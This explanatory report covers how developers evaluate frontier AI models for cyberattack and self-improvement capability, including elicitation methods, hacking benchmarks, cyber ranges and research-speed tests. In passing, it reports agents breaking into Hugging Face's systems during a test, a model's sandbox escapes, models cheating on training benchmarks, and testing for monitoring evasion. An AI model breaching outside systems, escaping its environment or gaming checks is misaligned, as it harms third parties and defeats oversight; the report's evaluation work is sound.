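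Testers who have only the ordinary model can adjust its score to account for refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example from a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge. GPT-5.4 scored 65% without adjustment and 83.8% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The adjustment moved the model above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, the score it has fixed in advance as a warning sign for this test.

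Counting every refusal as correct probably overstates what a model knows, so it is a cautious way to show that the model falls below a threshold. SecureBio instead scored Astra only on the questions it answered. This gives a better estimate if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, but it overstates what a model knows if the model refuses mostly hard questions.

A helpful-only variant provides more direct evidence. OpenAI tested one alongside the ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra on a task about which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. The helpful-only variant scored 0.45 and the ordinary model 0.42, both far below the warning level of 0.75, so refusals had little effect on the ordinary model's score. However, a helpful-only variant is not the version developers release, and the training that removes its refusals may slightly change its other abilities.

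### Tools and thinking time

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It lets a model, which could otherwise only produce text, run a program, read the error message and try again, or divide a job among copies of itself. Attackers can build scaffolds too, so OpenAI aims to test with the best ones available.

For its most demanding tests of Astra, OpenAI ran the model in Codex at the Ultra setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents that each took on part of the work. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, and it needed another 12 to make its attack work on the official stable release. It took up to 12 hours to gain control of the operating system.

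A time limit could have changed these results. OpenAI had used limits of two and six hours when it reported GPT-5.6's scores on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. If OpenAI had also stopped the browser test after six hours, it would have recorded a failure for a model it later rated Critical.

Developers can also vary a model's reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it does before it answers or acts. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replaced single scores with curves that show performance at different levels of effort. The top of the curve matters most for ruling out high-risk capability. If the score is still rising at the highest setting, an attacker who spends more will probably get better results from the model. If the curve has flattened, extra thinking alone is unlikely to help much.

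A curve can also be flat because the test is too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. More effort sometimes makes a model do worse. OpenAI found this on PostTrainBench Lite, in which a model has to improve a smaller model through further training. Models at higher effort sometimes did worse because they focused too narrowly on the test. Testers therefore need to try several effort settings, since the highest may not give the best result.

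OpenAI has not always used the most generous conditions in its self-improvement tests. It gave models five hours on PostTrainBench Lite, while the full version allows ten. On MLE-Bench Revised, a collection of data science competitions, it used a scaffold with extra computing power to produce strong reference solutions, then scored the models without that scaffold. Both choices are reasonable ways to save time and computing power when comparing models, but they are harder to defend when the results are used to support a finding that GPT-5.6 is below High, because OpenAI already had a way to push the models harder on each test.

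It is difficult to tell from these cards how much a better scaffold helps. OpenAI's own cyber tests compare different models on the same scaffold, but measuring the scaffold's effect would require testing the same model on a weak scaffold and a strong one. Comparisons between models can also depend on the output limit. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. Astra used about a quarter as much output text, so a tight limit would hold Sol back more, and the gap between their scores would partly reflect Sol's longer output.

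### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails may still succeed if it can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI summarised in its card, show how large this effect can be. Sol's average success rate across 11 long attack scenarios was 28%, but it solved 7 of them (64%) at least once. A developer could report either figure as its headline result.

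Whether to measure a model by its average success rate or by whether it succeeds at least once depends on the attack. An attacker looking for a flaw in a browser can fail repeatedly on a private copy without anyone noticing, so one success is enough. Inside a company's network, each mistake may alert the defenders, so the average success rate is more relevant. OpenAI gives a similar reason for scoring CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, by how consistently a model succeeds over three attempts. On OpenAI's cyber range, a set of simulated networks, one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass.

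A model that failed all 16 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 17%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, an attacker who could make 50 attempts would be almost certain to succeed. OpenAI reported that the August version of Sol failed a scenario about getting past a firewall, which the older GPT-5.5 had passed. Sol may be worse at that task, or it may have been unlucky.

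### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular kind of task. An attacker who has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests and to get better at hacking. OpenAI therefore treats fine-tuning as part of proper elicitation when it plans to release the weights. It may also require a new assessment when it decides to release a model's weights or let customers fine-tune an existing model.

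OpenAI did this kind of testing before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below High in both categories.

The developer of a closed model can skip this fine-tuning step if it assumes that outsiders will never get the weights. But thieves could fine-tune stolen weights just as they could published ones. A model rated below High in every category might also have weaker protection against theft, even though that rating depends on the assumption that nobody will steal and retrain it.

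### What a lower bound means for a claim of inability

OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, because somebody may later find a better prompt, build a better scaffold or use more computing power. Better elicitation could therefore overturn a finding that a model falls below a threshold, but not a finding that it exceeds one.

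Unless cheating or memorised answers have inflated it, a model's test score is a lower bound on what the model could score with the best possible elicitation. If the score is above the level that corresponds to the threshold, the model has therefore crossed the threshold. If the score is below that level, the developer still has to estimate how many points the best possible elicitation would add, and can rule the threshold out only if the total is also below that level.

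*g* can't be measured directly because that would require the best possible elicitation. A flat curve at high effort is some evidence that it is small. The reason a model fails can also be evidence. To rule out Critical for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it search widely used software for flaws in campaigns lasting several days, with a large computing budget and automated checks on its progress. Sol found promising flaws but built no working exploit of critical severity against software in its standard configuration. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue, rather than too narrow a search.

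If that diagnosis is right, more computing power alone would probably not have been enough, which strengthens the case that the model falls below the threshold. But a better scaffold might supply some of the missing judgement, for example by having a second model rank the leads. OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that new scaffolds, longer runs, different prompts or fine-tuning could bring out more capability than its tests did.

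In August, OpenAI called the same results both an upper and a lower bound. It wrote that it tested models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities", and later that its evaluations "represent a lower bound". "Upper bound" makes sense only if it refers to the effort setting, since maximum effort is the most thinking a customer can buy. The model might still do better with another scaffold or more attempts.

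OpenAI says in its framework that it accounts for this uncertainty in its assessments. The GPT-5.6 and Astra cards include the warning about lower bounds but don't estimate the gap, so readers cannot tell how large a margin the company allowed. The company also promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations "as needed". A rule-out depends on the elicitation methods available when the developer made it, so it becomes less reliable as those methods improve.

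### What developers disclose about their settings

OpenAI discloses a good deal about the settings of some tests and much less about others.

| Test | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flaws in widely used software, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Large computing budget, parallel lines of work, campaigns of several days | Size of the budget, number of software projects, checkpoint |
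| Cyber range, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August 2026 | Near-final checkpoints, maximum effort, 16 attempts | How long before release OpenAI saved the checkpoints |
| Browser and operating system, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Ultra effort, up to 64 subagents, hours until success | Total computing used, number of runs, checkpoint, whether the variant was helpful-only |

Changes in settings also make it hard to compare one card with the next. On ExploitGym, OpenAI replaced the time limits it had used for GPT-5.6 with a limit on output and adopted a newer version of the test that keeps the model offline. It changed the scoring and software for ExploitBench too, which raised scores slightly. The scores given for earlier models may not be for the versions customers first received, because OpenAI takes its comparison figures from later versions.

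The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) lists six versions that Anthropic tested during development, from an early one with little fine-tuning to the release model. Two were helpful-only. Some versions did better in cybersecurity and others in biology and related fields, so testing only one could have missed the model's best performance in some category. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind disclosed that it gave the model between 5 and 30 attempts at each hacking challenge, depending on the difficulty, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

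Outside testers are often short of time, which also limits elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra for abilities that would help it evade monitoring. It warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete the tests of Astra working as an agent. If a card names an outside tester but not how much time or computing power it had, readers can't tell much about how hard the tester pushed the model.

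The most serious omission for ruling out high risk is the size of the search budget. OpenAI describes the computing power used in its July search for flaws only as "high". Many criminal groups could afford to go further than OpenAI did if the search cost $10,000, but very few could if it cost $10 million.

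## Gathering evidence on cyberattack capability

Developers measure hacking ability with a series of increasingly realistic tests. The simplest are puzzles with known solutions that a computer can mark. The hardest give the model a real browser, phone or database and ask it to find a previously unknown way in. Puzzles are easy to repeat and compare, but a good score on them is weak evidence that a model could attack a real company. The hardest tests give much better evidence, but they take longer and are harder to compare across models.

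OpenAI moved to harder tests in this series as its models improved between August 2025 and July 2026. The simpler tests became too easy, and the question changed from whether a model reached the High threshold to whether it reached the Critical one.

According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the company chose the tests for its High cyber threshold by studying past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm. It concluded that each attack had required three skills: finding advanced, practically useful exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. In December 2025, OpenAI had three tests that roughly corresponded to these skills.

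### Hacking puzzles

Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles that security professionals and students solve for practice or in competitions. The designer hides a short secret text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or website, and the player must exploit that weakness to read the flag. OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools and lets it run commands. The model succeeds if it retrieves the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of its attempt. OpenAI once reported separate scores for high-school, university and professional puzzles, but by December 2025 its models had improved so much that it reported only the professional ones.

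These puzzles test only part of the second way of reaching High, which is to automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The player knows that every puzzle has a solution, whereas someone examining a real program may spend weeks looking for a flaw that isn't there. OpenAI acknowledges that the puzzles test isolated skills along a path laid out in advance. They don't show whether a model could plan a campaign, deceive employees or adapt when defenders respond. The puzzles are also public, so a model may have seen some of the solutions during training.

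For GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran each puzzle 16 times and reported pass@12, which counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a puzzle on only 10% of attempts has a 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%, chance of solving it at least once in 12. This generous scoring suits a test meant to rule out a capability, because even a model that succeeds only occasionally will get a high score.

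### Flaws in real web applications

CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications such as online shops, content-management systems and business software. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble adapting the other six to its own systems. The model gets a general description of its task but no source code or description of the flaw, so it has to probe the application from outside, as many attackers would. It succeeds if it exploits the flaw in an isolated copy of the application.

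OpenAI's experts consider these flaws fairly straightforward, so the test mainly measures reliability. OpenAI reports the average success rate of a single attempt. By this measure, the model that scored 72% on the imaginary puzzle above would score 10%. OpenAI says reliability makes an attack cheaper and harder to notice.

A high score would be far from enough to show that a model has reached the High threshold. OpenAI notes that flaws in web applications have limited value to attackers compared with flaws in operating systems. The flaws in the test are also public knowledge, so a model might recognise one from its training instead of discovering it.

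### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes cyber ranges as "controlled, simulated networks that mimic real-world systems". AISI gives an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the agent works towards it on its own over many steps. OpenAI designed its range to test the same ability. The model has to make a plan, exploit the kinds of weaknesses that real networks have, and chain these exploits together to reach the goal.

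This test is the most relevant of the three to the first way of reaching High, automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. But in December 2025, OpenAI's range had no defenders or monitoring that might have interrupted the model. Its networks also had fewer irrelevant files and accounts than real ones to lead the model away from the best route.

A range like this is therefore better for showing that a model falls below High than for showing that it reaches High. If a model can't complete an operation on a simplified network that nobody is monitoring, it probably can't do so on a real one, assuming the testers elicited its full ability. If it succeeds, the testers still don't know how it would perform against a company that actively defends its network.

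### How the rule-out for High wore away

OpenAI's puzzle scores rose quickly in the second half of 2025, from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs. In an interview for Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the growing risk mainly to models' ability to work for long periods. He added that defenders could easily catch the brute-force attacks that this makes possible. Neither the puzzles nor the range included defenders, so they couldn't confirm whether he was right.

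Outside evidence suggests that models also improved on challenges other than OpenAI's. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored close to zero on the hardest group of challenges until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. These challenges require expert skills, such as combining several vulnerabilities. Irregular attributed the increase partly to better scaffolds, the software around the models, and partly to better reasoning and training data.

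On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and wrote in the system card that the new models had no "plausible chance" of being High in cybersecurity. It is possible to prepare for High and still find that a particular model falls short, but this is a strong claim for a model with these results:

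| Test | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| Professional puzzles | Strong, but below OpenAI's threshold for potentially High |
| CVE-Bench | 8 percentage points above GPT-5.1, 11 below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| OpenAI's cyber range | Passed 6 of 9 scenarios; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 7 |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | 83% average success |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | 100% average success |
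| Irregular, avoiding detection | 73% average success |

OpenAI argued that excelling on all three of its own tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High. GPT-5.2 failed a third of the range scenarios, so by this reasoning it was below High regardless of its other results. It failed mostly on the more complicated scenarios, which required combining several stages of an attack. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 could not reliably run a whole operation by itself.

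It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.2 was below High. OpenAI based its three-test requirement on past attacks that had needed all three skills, but attackers can supply some of those skills themselves. A gang that is good at moving through networks but bad at finding flaws would benefit from a model with the opposite strengths. If a shortage of skilled people limits the gang, the model could remove a bottleneck, which is the general condition for High, even if it couldn't complete an operation alone.

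The same problem arises with OpenAI's looser description of High from December 2025, which includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions. OpenAI repeated this description in the GPT-5.2 card as the concrete meaning of the threshold. None of OpenAI's three tests involved a person working with the model. To measure assistance, OpenAI could have given moderately skilled people a difficult cyber range, let half of them use GPT-5.2, and compared how far each group got. Irregular's results suggest this experiment would have been worthwhile. GPT-5.2 solved many of Irregular's challenges cheaply, averaging $10.80 in usage fees for each success at finding and exploiting flaws.

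The rule-out did not last long. In February 2026, OpenAI began treating its models as High in cybersecurity, starting with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Harder puzzles and known flaws

The three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026 easily passed the company's High threshold on a new, harder set of puzzles. Models had solved most of the older puzzles, so OpenAI had selected 63 on which GPT-5.3-Codex did badly even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, scored 96.7%.

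Part of that increase may come from how OpenAI chose the puzzles. GPT-5.3-Codex probably failed some of them through bad luck, so it might have scored higher on a second try. But this effect can't explain a score close to 100%. Within about five months of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a set that OpenAI chose for its difficulty had become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. The smaller models' scores still differed. Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On CVE-Bench, the GPT-5.6 models did only slightly better than their predecessors.

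OpenAI also ran three tests that examine separate stages of an attack on more difficult software:

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | An old version of a browser's JavaScript engine, with broad hints about where a flaw is and what kind it is | Finding the flaw and triggering it; 183 flaws |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, together with the code that fixed it | Partial credit for 16 steps towards full control; 41 flaws |
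| ExploitGym | A known flaw in an ordinary program, V8 or the core of Linux, and an input that triggers it | A complete working attack, with no partial credit; 869 flaws |

Two of these tests check how the model succeeded as well as whether it did. In ExploitGym, an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. In SEC-bench Pro, the testers also run the model's input on a version of the engine with the flaw fixed, because an input that crashes both versions has probably triggered a different problem.

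OpenAI set no High or Critical thresholds for these tests and used them only to compare models. The tests are limited evidence about Critical because that threshold's first route requires unknown flaws, and the tests use known ones. A model that does well may have remembered a published description or fix. When GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried about this and built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better than Sol on this version. Unexpectedly, it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

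These tests can be dangerous to run. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### Open-ended research on real software

OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the Critical threshold was VulnLMP, the test described above in which the model searched at length for flaws in widely used software. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of hardened software, including browsers. Sol had to decide where to look, build its own tools, discard false leads and turn any real flaw into a working attack.

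In a search like this, a model can easily misidentify a result as important. Most inputs that crash a program are useless to an attacker, so OpenAI counted crashes only as leads. It counted a result from Sol as stronger evidence only if the testers could reproduce it and a separate verification system confirmed its effect.

Some of the flaws Sol found gave it limited control over what the program did, including one that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. But Sol never built a full exploit chain, a series of linked attacks that gets from the first flaw to the attacker's goal, and the verification system confirmed no other result at the Critical level.

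OpenAI also disclosed that the campaigns "were supervised and redirected over time", but did not say whether people or software did this. If people did, Sol failed even with some of the human help that the Critical threshold rules out, so the result is stronger evidence that it was below Critical. If another model did, the redirection was part of the scaffold.

However, VulnLMP has a weakness as a warning system. OpenAI has a numerical threshold for its High puzzles, so it can see when a model is getting close. In VulnLMP, the clear result is a complete exploit, and a model that produces one may already be Critical. Partial successes can serve as a warning, but OpenAI did not specify how many would be too many. In August, about a month after publishing these results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

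### Irregular's tests on real systems

*FrontierCyber* describes Irregular's test on real systems, which is designed to make open-ended searches easier to compare. The challenges involve physical phones, routers, databases and other software, with their normal defences in place where possible. Each challenge fixes the system, the model's starting position and its goal. For example, the model might start from an ordinary app on a phone and have to read a protected file. Irregular plants no flaws and suggests no method. It hides a flag that the model can obtain only by reaching the goal, so Irregular can confirm success even if the model takes an unexpected route.

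Irregular can't know how difficult such a challenge is, or even whether anyone can solve it. Before each evaluation, it estimates the difficulty from features such as how complex the software is and how thoroughly other researchers have examined it, then sorts the challenges into four levels. Afterwards, it compares these estimates with the models' results.

OpenAI reported these results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor:

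| Estimated difficulty | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Medium | 5 of 80 | 10 of 77 |
| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4 of 67 |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |

Sol solved slightly under 10% of the challenges. Each success means that the model got into a real system, so the score is more serious than the same score on an ordinary test. Sol found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used products. One let database users with read-only access change or delete data, and another let a malicious phone app read other apps' private information. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the flaws, so Sol's advantage was mostly that it solved more challenges.

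Whether this record is consistent with a finding below Critical depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean in the threshold. Nineteen successes could count as many, although several could involve the same product and some were on challenges that Irregular expected to be easy. FrontierCyber also includes some older software with known flaws, and OpenAI did not report how many of the 19 successes depended on unknown ones. Irregular concluded that Sol still had limitations against hardened targets and in organising and concealing an attack. This conclusion supports OpenAI's verdict, but it is a judgement by experts who looked at the details, and the score alone would not have been enough to decide whether Sol fell below Critical.

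The zero at the Elite level is also less decisive than it looks. Sol attempted only nine Elite challenges. It also solved a slightly larger share of the Medium challenges than of the Easy ones, which suggests that the difficulty estimates are rough. OpenAI reported only complete solutions, although Irregular also records partial progress, such as finding a real flaw without reaching the goal. A model that came close on five Elite challenges would be much nearer to Critical than one that made no progress on any, but both would score zero.

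Irregular warns against comparing results from tests run at different times. Vendors fix flaws and researchers publish new techniques, so a challenge can become harder or easier within a few months. Testers should run both models on the same version of the test at the same time and report the dates. OpenAI gave no dates for the two models' runs. It said only that the number of challenges varied slightly because some devices were unavailable.

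Irregular's simpler challenges were by then close to saturated. Both models solved all 22 of the medium and hard ones at least once. Sol's average success rate was 98% on simulated network attacks and 91% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 56% on avoiding detection. GPT-5.5's results were almost the same. Difficulty avoiding detection would hamper an attack on a monitored network, but not a search for flaws in a private copy of a browser, and such a search is enough for the first route to Critical.

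### The UK institute's attack simulations

AISI tests models on short puzzles as well as cyber ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and two ranges: The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

Before the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI early access to Sol. The model scored 95% on expert puzzles, with a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5. It completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. This is a much larger improvement than Irregular found, possibly because long simulated attacks depend more on persistence and planning than on skill at any single step.

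Sol never completed another range, Doing Life, which has more protection, including antivirus software on every machine. It reached step 21 of 23 in three of its ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 got that far once. Sol's seven successes on one range and none on the other don't show that ordinary defences stop it. AISI considered the two ranges about equally difficult overall, and Sol had already dealt with most of the network's protections each time it got within two steps of the end. Testing the same network with and without antivirus software would measure the software's effect much more directly.

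AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone directed it to. AISI pointed out that real company networks are larger and more complicated than its test ranges. Real attackers must also gain that initial access, for example by deceiving an employee, and the tests don't cover this step.

These results are more relevant to High than to Critical. They show that Sol could link dozens of steps without help, which is a large part of automating an operation. But a model could complete every one of these ranges and still be below Critical, because weakly defended networks may not count as "reasonably hardened" and completing a standard attack does not show that a model can invent a new strategy.

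The published figures for GPT-5.5 also vary. In a web post about models' cyber autonomy, AISI reported that it completed The Last Ones three times, one more than OpenAI reported. With only ten attempts, this difference means little. The difference on expert puzzles is larger, with Digital Watch reporting 71.4% and OpenAI's card 85%. AISI may have changed the tasks or the test conditions in between, so the most reliable comparison is between two models in the same card.

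The amount of computing power can also change the results. According to The Decoder, AISI found that models got further through The Last Ones when they could produce more text, and that even the best models' progress had not levelled off. The published chart extends to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A model that fails on one of these ranges might therefore succeed with a larger token budget. The Decoder also noted that the tests of GPT-5.5 had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for setting off alarms. A larger budget may therefore be more useful to a model in the simulation than to an attacker who has to stay hidden.

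### Google DeepMind's early-warning scores

Google DeepMind sets an early-warning score below each critical capability level. When a model passes this score, the company considers it close enough to the level to begin preparing, though the model may not have reached it. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the early-warning score for cybersecurity but had not reached the critical capability level.

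OpenAI's puzzle threshold has a similar purpose, since passing it means only that a model is potentially High. An early-warning score is most useful when the tests include challenges that current models fail. If models already solve almost everything, their scores can hardly rise, and the developer gets no warning of the next improvement. The hard challenges in Google DeepMind's set therefore matter more than the average score across the whole set.

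Solving even a hard challenge shows only that a model has a rare skill. Google DeepMind's cyber level depends on additional harm, so the company still needs to estimate that harm.

### Anthropic's cyber evidence

Anthropic uses several of the same tests as OpenAI. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it reported results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long attack scenarios. It also used two tests based on real software, one on open-source programs and one on Firefox 147. AISI tested the model on its own ranges.

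SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in open-source programs almost as often as Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 model, but was well behind at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic attributed this partly to its decision not to train Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. OpenAI similarly judged GPT-5.6 to be better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Developers therefore need to report the two abilities separately, because a single average could rise when a model becomes more useful to defenders, even if its ability to attack has barely changed.

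On 1 September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the newer model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic also wrote that it saw "no indication that [Opus 5.5] can develop novel offensive capabilities".

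That statement resembles a finding that the model falls below the second route to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires novel strategies. But Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, so it didn't have to say what would have counted as an indication. Tests that start from known flaws provide little evidence for or against novelty. Stronger evidence would come from tests like FrontierCyber, in which the model has to find its own way into a real system, and from experts who examine whether its methods were new.

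Anthropic still responded to the capabilities Opus 5.5 showed in testing by choosing a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, even though this meant blocking more harmless requests.

Anthropic updated its strongest models again in November. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was better at discovering vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its test environment. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it. Evidence of Mythos's capabilities therefore applies to Fable too, and Fable is safer to offer to the public only to the extent that its safeguards work.

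## Gathering evidence on AI self-improvement capability

OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds concern how fast a whole company does research, but its tests measure how well a model performs single tasks. OpenAI therefore has to estimate a model's effect on company-wide research speed from its results on those tasks.

A test score alone isn't enough to estimate how much a model speeds up research, because the speedup also depends on how much time researchers spend on the tested task. Suppose a new model instantly fixes 80% of the bugs in researchers' experiments. Researchers who spend 10% of their time on bugs would save 8% of their time and finish projects about 1.09 times as fast, while those who spend 40% would save 32% and finish about 1.47 times as fast.

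A developer can instead observe its own staff using the model. This is closer to what the threshold describes, but it takes time, and employees usually work with several models at once.

### The tests OpenAI replaced

OpenAI based its earlier tests on the work of research engineers. Monorepo-Bench gave a model coding tasks from the company's own code base, and hidden tests checked the result. MLE-Bench used 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model. In PaperBench, a model had to reproduce the results of 20 published machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) consisted of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day.

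OpenAI changed much of this suite in July 2026, in the same system card that gave its verdict on GPT-5.6. It said Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated and some OPQA problems "were not solvable under test conditions". It also wanted longer, more realistic tasks.

A saturated test can make a model look closer to High than it is, while unsolvable problems make it look weaker. If 5 of 20 problems have no solution under the test conditions, no model can score above 75%, so a developer that set its warning level at 80% would never get a warning. OpenAI was right to drop OPQA, but low OPQA scores were part of its evidence about earlier models, and that evidence is weaker than it looked.

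Replacing the tests also made it harder to decide which scores would count as High, because a developer needs some experience with a test to know which score corresponds to a useful engineer. OpenAI ran some older models on the new tests for comparison, which shows whether GPT-5.6 improved, but not how close it came to High.

### The five new tests

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Share of 41 bugs solved |
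| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Improvement over a baseline, provided the code is correct |
| NanoGPT | Make the training of a small language model faster | Share of the baseline training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Train a raw model to do well on a given benchmark | Share of the gap to a professionally trained version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve data science competitions | Rank among strong solutions made with AI |

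The debugging test is the most similar to OpenAI researchers' daily work. Experienced researchers originally took hours or days to solve each of its 41 bugs. OpenAI considers debugging a likely early sign of faster research, because bugs waste computing power and delay results, and finding them often means searching through a lot of information without building anything new. The test also includes six auditing tasks, in which the model has to rediscover misbehaving models or faulty training environments without being told what to look for.

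The test has no proper human baseline, however. OpenAI staff solved every bug in the set, so humans score 100% by definition. But that score combines the work of many people, most of whom presumably knew the experiment they were debugging. A single mid-career engineer working through all 41 bugs would probably fail to solve some of them. OpenAI could find out how many by giving the bugs to engineers who had not seen them. Until it does, a score of 70% or 80% could be above or below what the assistant described in the High threshold would get.

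KernelGen 1P tests a more specialised skill, writing fast kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one of the basic calculations in an AI model. A faster kernel speeds up every training run that uses it, so one success can help the whole company, whereas fixing a bug usually helps one experiment. The test uses OpenAI's own hardware, for which there is presumably little public code that a model could have memorised. OpenAI checks that the model doesn't cheat, for example by moving the calculation to an ordinary processor or making the timer record too short a time.

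In the NanoGPT test, the model gets one H100, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia, and has to modify a training program so that a small language model reaches a target level of quality sooner. If the original program takes time *t*₀ and the model's version takes *t*, the score is

(*t*₀ − *t*) / *t*₀,

with a minimum of 0. A score of 50% means the new program is twice as fast. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it needs 27.62% of the original time and is about 3.6 times as fast. The scale gets steeper towards the top. Moving from 0% to 10% makes training 1.11 times as fast as before, but moving from 72% to 82% makes it about 1.56 times as fast. Equal gains in score therefore don't represent equal gains in speed.

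NanoGPT is the only one of the five tests for which OpenAI gives a human record. Even a model that beat that record would not necessarily reach the High threshold, because an engineer also has to decide which programs are worth speeding up and work with people changing the same code. OpenAI points out that the test doesn't show whether a model can design and run full-scale training, where a single mistake can waste weeks of work on many thousands of chips.

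PostTrainBench Lite covers the stage after a model has learned from general text, when developers train it to answer questions or use tools. The model under test gets a small untuned model, one H100, internet access and a target benchmark. It has to choose the training data and the method, run the training, and use intermediate results to decide what to try next. OpenAI combines three small models with four benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, programming and tool use. The score for each of the 12 combinations is

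(*S*_trial − *S*_base) / (*S*_instruct − *S*_base),

limited to values between 0 and 1. *S*_base is the small model's score before training, *S*_trial its score after training, and *S*_instruct the score of a version its makers tuned themselves. If these are 20%, 50% and 70%, the result is 30/50, or 0.6. An AI judge gives zero to any attempt it classifies as cheating, such as training on the benchmark's own questions.

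The score is capped at 1, so the test can show that a model matches a professional team's result but not by how much it exceeds it. The comparison is also slightly unfair to both sides, because the professionals tuned their version to be good at many things, whereas the tested model has to raise the score on only one benchmark but gets just five hours and one chip.

MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems, some from the original MLE-Bench and others from 2025 and 2026, including a contest to predict how cells behave. The model can submit up to three solutions and see how each performs. OpenAI ranks its result among solutions that AI produced with extra computing power. This avoids the problem that models now do very well against the human competitors on many Kaggle tasks, but the ranking is weak evidence of how the model compares with an engineer. OpenAI acknowledges that the new version is closer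 to saturation than the old one but considers its results more informative.

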